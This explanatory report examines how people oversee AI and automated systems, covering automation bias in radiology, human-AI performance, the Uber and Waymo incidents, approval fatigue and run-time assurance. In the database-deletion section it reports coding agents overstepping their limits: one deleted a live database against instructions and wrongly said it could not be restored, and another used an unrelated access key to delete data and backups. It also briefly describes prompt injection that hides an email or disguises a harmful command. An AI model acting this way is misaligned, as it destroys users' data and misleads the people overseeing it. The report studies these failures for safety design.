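Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

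| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the gaps reflect both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. A wrong rating also doesn't always affect a patient's care, since a clear scan and a benign finding get different ratings but both mean there is no sign of cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts can be misled, but it can't reliably show how often this happens in hospitals.

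A study from July 2026 did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked slightly less closely at these cases. The researchers had chosen unusually many cases that the tool got wrong, so the study doesn't show how often the tool misses cancers.

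False alarms had the opposite effect in this study. Among healthy women's mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The tool scored how suspicious each marked area was, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram with no score above 35 out of 100, the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two.

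Experience seems to help people reject some false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. When AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. But each group gave only 30 such ratings, and very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still made many errors.

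People may be bad at judging advice, whatever its source. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

AI can still improve results overall if its errors are rare enough. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also describes, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no higher with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), which is some evidence that the radiologists weren't missing more tumours. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

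### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

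The result depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the pair outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%. On birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

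Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the data may be wrong.

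Companies may still have reason to keep people in decisions despite these averages. The experiments mostly measured accuracy or quality on chosen tasks, but a person may also be there to take responsibility or notice a situation outside the task. In the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

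People can also gain too little from a good system. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why access helped so little. The doctors may have asked poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one wouldn't necessarily help doctors who reject its correct answers.

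Another trial tested whether 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could resist bad advice from a language model. Some received ordinary suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Sánchez reports that the second group reasoned less accurately. The training therefore didn't fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course helped at all.

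### Losing skill

A person who relies on a system may also get worse at the task without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, looked for this effect in colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen. At four Polish centres, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

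The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Other changes between the two periods, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some or all of the fall. The study also can't show whether any loss of skill would last. Sánchez's search found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose diagnostic skill after using AI.

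Doctors find more adenomas while the AI is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of examinations that found at least one from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a clinic had both this gain of 14.4 percentage points with the AI on and the Polish study's loss of 6.0 points with it off, AI would increase the total found unless it was off in more than about 71% of examinations. This comparison is rough because the two studies had different patients and doctors. It also counts all adenomas equally, although the gain in the trial was mostly in small ones.

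### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, gives this sequence:

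1. About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme.
2. At 5.6 seconds, the software detected Herzberg. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it didn't correctly predict her path.
3. At 1.2 seconds, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, too late for its braking system to avoid it. Uber's design didn't allow emergency braking merely to make a crash less severe and relied on the operator to act.
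4. About 1 second before impact, the operator looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software in a self-driving Uber SUV wasn't designed for the situation it encountered. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

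Uber had also removed protections against an inattentive operator. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, and had stopped putting a second operator in each car. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely checked how its operators behaved.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash and the company's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the term "automation complacency" blames a person for a loss of vigilance that was predictable after the car had completed the test route 72 times.

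Earlier incidents support Green's point about vigilance. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's 40 test cars in Tempe had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. That is about one per car in a year and a half, so an operator could work for months without seeing one. The operator in the fatal crash was watching television on the job, which is more than a lapse of attention, but a company can expect some operators to become distracted, and Uber had few ways to notice or compensate. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's braking system available again.

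### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask the user to approve a command before they run it. As in the test car, the user has to watch for a rare failure among many routine events. If an agent makes 200 requests a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and each takes 20 seconds to read, the user would spend over an hour a day reading and meet a harmful request about every five days. A user could easily start clicking "approve" without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue.

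A high approval rate doesn't prove overreliance. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests. To measure overreliance, a developer has to know what share of harmful requests users approve, which it could estimate by occasionally inserting test requests that look dangerous but do nothing.

Users have more reason to read each request when software asks less often. If software could safely allow 90% of the requests in the example without asking, the user would get 20 a day, and one in 100 of those would be harmful. The user would then see one harmful request for about every 33 minutes of reading, instead of one for about every five and a half hours. This works only if the software doesn't let harmful requests through, and an attacker may try to make one look routine.

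An attacker may also manipulate what the user sees. The email in the EchoLeak attack contained instructions for Microsoft's assistant not to mention the email, and an injection could likewise make a coding agent describe a harmful command as a routine update. Ordinary software should therefore take the exact command, or the recipient and contents of a message, directly from the action and show them in the approval request. This helps only users who understand the command, so human approval is a weak last defence for designs that depend on it, such as CaMeL when its policies block a task and Meta's Rule of Two when an agent needs all three risky properties.

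### Explanations and displayed confidence

Many designers try to reduce overreliance by having the system explain its answers, but the evidence conflicts. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how people and AI performed together. Their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations.

The earlier analysis mostly covered systems that weren't generative, while the later one covered only generative AI, which can produce explanations in ordinary language. The later result was also exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in their tasks or participants.

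An explanation can improve average performance while making overreliance worse. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and its user accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The user and system together are right 78% of the time. If explanations make every answer more convincing, the user might accept 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Their combined accuracy then rises to 88.5%, even though the user accepts more wrong answers. In an experiment where only half of the system's answers are right, the same change would lower their combined accuracy from 70% to 62.5%. Explanations with the same effect on users can therefore look useful or harmful depending on how often the system in the experiment is right.

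An explanation reduces overreliance only if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Sánchez warns that many explanations of medical AI are approximations computed after the model has made its prediction. They may not match how the model reached its answer, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

Showing users a model's confidence has a similar weakness, because a model can be confident and wrong. In the 2024 analysis, doing so had no significant effect. Dratsch nevertheless told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that he recommends showing the probability of each output. He also suggests teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography tool's low scores may have helped readers dismiss false alarms, but a cancer that the tool missed could also have a low score, or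 none.

### Deciding first, warnings and cheaper checks

A system can withhold its answer until the user has given one. The user then has an independent judgement to compare with the system's, and the operator can record how often the user and the system disagree. This takes more time, and the user may still defer to the system. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms with AI after making an initial judgement. Some changed their rating because the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

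Warnings can make people more aware of errors without making them check much more. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that uses a second language model to flag possible problems in a chatbot's answers, such as overconfidence or invented facts. The tool recorded 45 users' conversations for one week without showing warnings, then showed warnings for a second week. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But the share of flagged answers that users questioned, corrected or asked the chatbot to support rose only from 8.7% to 10.8%, an increase that could be due to chance.

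The tool flagged about 44% of answers in the second week, and people tend to ignore warnings that appear so often. Some users may also have checked answers outside the chat, which the logs wouldn't show, although users reported checking elsewhere slightly less while the warnings were on. One user felt more comfortable trusting answers that the tool hadn't flagged. A warning system can create a new risk of omission errors, because people may treat the absence of a warning as proof that an answer is right.

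People skip checks because they take effort, so one remedy is to make checking easier. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may explain why AI helps more in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take almost as much thought as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a chatbot should link each claim to the passage that supports it, and a coding agent should provide tests the user can run. Such checks do little to catch omissions. If the software marks nothing on a mammogram, the radiologist still has to search the whole image.

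## What changes when a system acts with no human in the loop?

A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, and on the loop if they supervise and may step in, as the operator of Uber's test car was meant to do. When nobody does either, a system's outputs directly become actions. Errors can then take effect before anyone can stop them, and some of the damage is permanent. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a long task. When a company runs many copies of one model, the copies tend to fail together.

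### Errors over many steps

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would therefore get through 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

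These figures are only a rough guide, partly because an agent can recover from errors. A coding agent, for example, may correct its code after running a test that fails. If it repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. But with no person watching, the agent or other software has to detect the errors, and a model that checks its own work may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

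Steps also depend on one another. An agent that gets every step wrong on 1% of its tasks and every step right on the rest still averages 99% reliability per step, but it completes 99% of its tasks rather than the 37% the formula predicts. Real agents fall between this extreme and full independence. One that misreads a file at step 3 may base the next 50 steps on the mistake, so errors cluster in runs that have already gone wrong. The formula then predicts too few flawless runs, and it doesn't measure how badly the others go.

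### Nine seconds to delete a database

The damage an error does before anyone stops it depends on how fast the system acts and how long people take to notice. If an agent makes ten changes a minute and its owner notices a problem after half an hour, the owner has 300 changes to examine.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and got it back. The agent had permission to delete the database, and Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input, so the instruction made a deletion less likely but not impossible.

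In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds, according to its founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send the hosting company, Railway, a single command to delete a storage volume, which also held the backups. A person could have read and stopped that command in time only if the software had asked for approval first.

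Both accounts come from the customers. Lemkin and Crane also published the agents' explanations of what they had done, but these are weak evidence of the cause because a model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text.

Railway later recovered PocketOS's data, so neither deletion was permanent. Whether someone can undo an action depends largely on the system around it. Deleting a file, for example, does far less harm if there is a copy that the agent can't reach. Other actions can't be reversed by the operator once they happen. A company can't recall an email that a stranger has read, and fixing Copilot wouldn't have retrieved any data that had already reached an attacker's server. In 2026, AI developers also disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems without authorisation.

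### One fault in every car

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a 0.1% chance of stalling on a given day. On average, one car stalls each day. If the stalls are independent, the chance that ten or more cars stall on the same day is about one in nine million. If they all have the same cause, such as a software fault that appears only in certain weather, there may be no stalls for 1,000 days and then 1,000 at once. The average is the same, but a city can tow one car a day far more easily than 1,000 on the same day.

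Waymo's recalls show how many vehicles one software fault can affect. Besides the flooded-road recall, the company issued another in 2026 because its software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. NHTSA lists that recall as covering 3,871 vehicles. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

Because the cars share software, one correction can also reach all of them within days, which isn't possible with human drivers. But the correction may not work, and a new release can introduce a fault in every car just as quickly.

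Correlated errors also weaken automatic checks. If two independent reviewers each miss 5% of harmful actions, only 0.25% get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and receives the same input, it may miss nearly everything the first missed and so add little protection. Using different models helps only to the extent that their weaknesses differ, and on some BrowseSafe++ tasks adapted attacks succeeded against every agent.

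### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up, and some of the delayed responses added to congestion. Waymo then paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

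At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 people were on duty at any time to assist its global fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. If each person could answer two requests a minute, together they could handle 140. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car would have to wait. At 200, the backlog would grow by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait more than four minutes for an answer. The real response times aren't public, but in any such system, delays are short until requests exceed capacity and then grow rapidly.

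CBS News gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, a failure rate below 1% when compared with 7,000 successful crossings. The stops were more disruptive than they would have been if spread over a year, because they came on one evening when the city most needed clear roads. A city supervisor said that stalled cars had kept emergency vehicles from reaching the substation. The true number of stops may be higher. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that Waymo's lawyer declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled because of the delays, calling the number a trade secret.

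Explanations for the stops also differ. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo's staff, while Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, considered both possibilities soon after the event. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Smith also noticed that some cars were blocking one another. Staff might then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

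Smith also questions whether such cars really drive without a person. Engineers rate automated driving from level 0 to level 5. Within set areas or conditions, a level 4 car must handle its own failures and stop safely without anyone taking over. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for advice is arguably only level 3, where a person must be ready to step in.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. By the time of the blackout, it had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The company responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the backlog in the next blackout, but it removes a human check from some of those crossings.

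It's less clear whether the change would help in a different kind of emergency. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Cyprus Mail that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked in July 2026 for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July.

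### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses in Austin and Atlanta, then drove past them.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Two features that were each reasonable on their own had together made cars drive past children getting on and off school buses. The software already had a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way.

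The filing also shows how long a fleet can repeat an error before its owner corrects it:

1. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September.
2. The first incident it knows of happened on 22 September.
3. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the cause.
4. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal schedule.
5. Cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident.

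The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district doubted that the correction had worked. In a November letter in NHTSA's files, it counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the correction failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists later violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which are stronger evidence and brought the total to 24.

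The district had also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test in early December. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A test in a car park may leave out whatever causes the error on the street, such as other traffic. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

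The January incident had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car approaching a stopped school bus in Austin just before 8 a.m. on 12 January. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

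This was the reverse of automation bias, because the software accepted a person's wrong answer. The software had correctly stopped the car, and the human check led it to commit a violation. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the assistant gave that answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether Waymo's 2025 correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the correction. A query isn't a finding that the correction failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo replied that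 it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true, because most of the later incidents may have happened between November and March. Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because schools close for the summer and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a small news site about the query, RQ26006, reports that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Without that total and the distance the cars drove, outsiders can't calculate whether incidents became rarer after the correction.

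Human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses far more often in total than Waymo's cars, which received 24 of the more than 7,000 violations Austin had issued, or about 0.3%. But an assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. A penalty may make one driver more careful, while a citation for one Waymo car changes nothing until engineers change the software for all of them. Comparing repeat violations is unfair to Waymo, though, because its cars together meet many more school buses than any one driver does. A fair comparison would count violations per stopped bus encountered.

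### Do driverless cars crash less often?

Evidence suggests that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but most of it comes from Waymo. In December 2025, the company claimed a fivefold reduction in crashes with injuries and a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

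Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo has an interest in both results, but companies must report many crashes to NHTSA, so other researchers can check the crash counts. The gaps are also so large that moderate errors in the human estimates wouldn't remove them.

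There is much less evidence on deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about two deaths over the 170 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by spring 2026. With such small numbers, chance could easily hide a real difference or create a false one.

Crash rates also leave out much of the harm in this section, such as when a car blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting anyone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo's cars had disrupted emergency services and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, despite the company's lower rate of serious crashes.

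Millions of ordinary miles are good evidence about common hazards, because driverless cars meet them in many places and conditions, but much weaker evidence about events that affect the whole fleet at once. San Francisco's driverless cars had a good safety record on the morning of the blackout, and nothing in it suggested that dozens of them would be stopped in intersections that night. The useful evidence about such events comes from the few large blackouts, storms and other emergencies the fleet has been through, no matter how many miles its cars have driven.

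## How can an operator limit the damage of a failure?

Some failures will get past every defence, so an operator has to plan for them. The operator can restrict where a system runs, pass doubtful cases to people, let simpler software take over when danger is near, and limit the damage any one action can do. The operator also has to notice when a system gets worse, which is difficult if the correct answers become known only months later or never.

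### Where a system may run

An operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving, is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to operate safely. A driverless taxi's domain might be mapped streets with speed limits of up to 45 mph, when visibility is at least 150 metres. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) writes such a domain as a logical formula, which software evaluates from the car's current sensor readings. If visibility falls to 140 metres, the formula becomes false and the car has left its domain.

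*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes forecasting conditions several steps ahead, so that the driver can be warned before the car leaves the conditions its makers planned for. The driver gets a warning if the probability of leaving them passes one threshold, and a critical warning if it passes a higher one. A car without a driver has to respond by itself. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that switch a car to a reduced form of operation as it approaches a limit, before ordinary driving becomes unsafe.

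These checks depend on relevant, timely information. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo in effect narrowed its cars' domain with weather controls and map changes. But the Atlanta storm flooded streets before an official alert was issued, so a rule that relied on such alerts would have taken effect too late.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions a system will meet, which also makes its operational design domain (ODD) hard to specify. The limits written for the whole system may also differ from those of the model's training data. For example, the specification for an aircraft landing system might allow any daylight approach in clear weather, although the training photographs include few snow-covered runways. A snowy runway would then pass the ODD check,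 but an out-of-distribution detector might flag it, so it makes sense to run both checks.

### When to ask a person

Even inside its domain, a model will be unsure about some cases. Let p be the probability that its answer is right, L the cost of an error, and C the cost of passing the case to a person. Acting alone costs (1 − p) × L on average, and deferring costs C. The system should therefore act alone only if

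p > 1 − C / L

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, the threshold for acting without review is 98%. Acting on an answer with a 97% chance of being right would cost $3 on average, more than the review.

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the software only needs to determine whether p is above the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it makes the same decision when p is 88% as when p is 96%. The costs can also vary by case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If a review at night costs $10, the night-time threshold becomes 90%.

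The rule in this form assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get a share r of cases wrong, a review is worth less and the threshold falls to 1 − C/L − r. With r at 5%, the system should act alone above 93%.

Reviews can take a lot of staff time. If 12% of 10,000 daily cases fall below the threshold and each review takes five minutes, reviewing those 1,200 cases takes 100 hours, or the full working day of about 13 people.

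Chow's rule also goes wrong when the model's confidence is inaccurate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 99% confidence, but only 95% of them are right. The system acts on all of them because the expected cost of errors is $1,000, while reviewing every answer would cost $2,000. The errors actually cost $5,000. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier research showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

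Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that a single threshold assumes confidence is equally reliable for all inputs. If a road-sign classifier is overconfident only in snow, the operator can set a higher threshold for snowy photographs or recalibrate the model for them. Both remedies need labelled examples of snowy signs. There are no labelled examples for inputs unlike anything in the training data, so Hendrickx and colleagues treat unfamiliarity as a separate reason to defer.

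Doubtful cases may also arrive together. Thirteen people can review 156 cases an hour. If 1,250 cases come in each hour and 12% are doubtful, they can just keep up. If a change in the inputs raises the doubtful share to 40%, the backlog grows by 344 cases an hour. Waymo's staff faced a similar backlog in the San Francisco blackout. Smart Cities Dive (2025) quotes a proposal by law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, which would test the staff as well as the software.

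Delay adds to the harm of deferring a case, so under Chow's rule the confidence threshold would fall during a backlog and the system would decide more cases alone. But a surge of doubtful cases often means that the inputs have changed, and the model's confidence is least reliable then. The operator then needs an option that depends on neither the model nor the reviewers, such as postponing every case that can wait.

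### A simple controller in reserve

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A safety system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run-time assurance, in which software monitors a main controller and overrides its commands when necessary to keep the system safe. The main controller in this case was the pilot, but it can also be a neural network.

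One common form, the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

- an advanced controller, often a learned one, that nobody has fully verified
- a simple backup controller that engineers have verified
- a decision module that switches to the backup when the system comes close to the limit of safe operation

The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't avoid doing so. A car with speed v and braking rate a can stop in time only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

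d ≥ v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the module must start braking when less than 27 metres remain.

The safety proof covers the backup, the decision module and the physics, so it holds for any main controller, and engineers needn't repeat it when they retrain that controller. This is a large advantage because full verification of realistic systems with learned parts remains out of reach, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). The backup can itself be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation.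 In a case study with groups of F-16s, this design provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The proof also assumes that the software has the wall's correct position. If a learned vision system misses the wall, the decision module gets no signal to brake. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is invalid if the real system differs much from the mathematical model behind it. They also advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts cost money, can fail and give attackers more to target.

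Aircraft suit this approach because engineers can define the danger as a number, such as height above the ground, and use physics to predict whether a recovery will work. No comparable formula separates true medical advice from false, and nobody has a simple, verified program that could take over from a chatbot and finish its answer. The nearest equivalent is refusing to answer, which can harm a user who needs help urgently.

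An agent's actions are easier to check than its text, because ordinary software can read the amount of a payment or the location of a file. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering and operations work, applies the Simplex pattern to learned agents by using a rules engine to choose between the agent and validated backup algorithms. Such rules could keep a payment below a limit but couldn't establish that the payment was a good idea.

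### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback has to end in a state where the system can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues note that cars and vertical-takeoff aircraft can come to rest, while a fixed-wing aircraft may have to fly in circles and a spacecraft may need a safe orbit. Circling is safe only until the aircraft runs low on fuel.

Stopping a self-driving car after a fault isn't always safe. On a freeway, another vehicle may hit it, and during the San Francisco blackout, stopped Waymo cars blocked traffic. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites research showing that when and how a car stops after a fault affects safety, and argues that designers shouldn't treat a car as simply working or not working. A car that has lost one sensor might do better to drive slowly to a side street than to stop in its lane.

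The best fallback for one car may not work for a whole fleet. One car can usually find somewhere to park, but a thousand cars may not all find spaces at once. Smart Cities Dive reports that during the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over so that it could bring them back to depots in waves.

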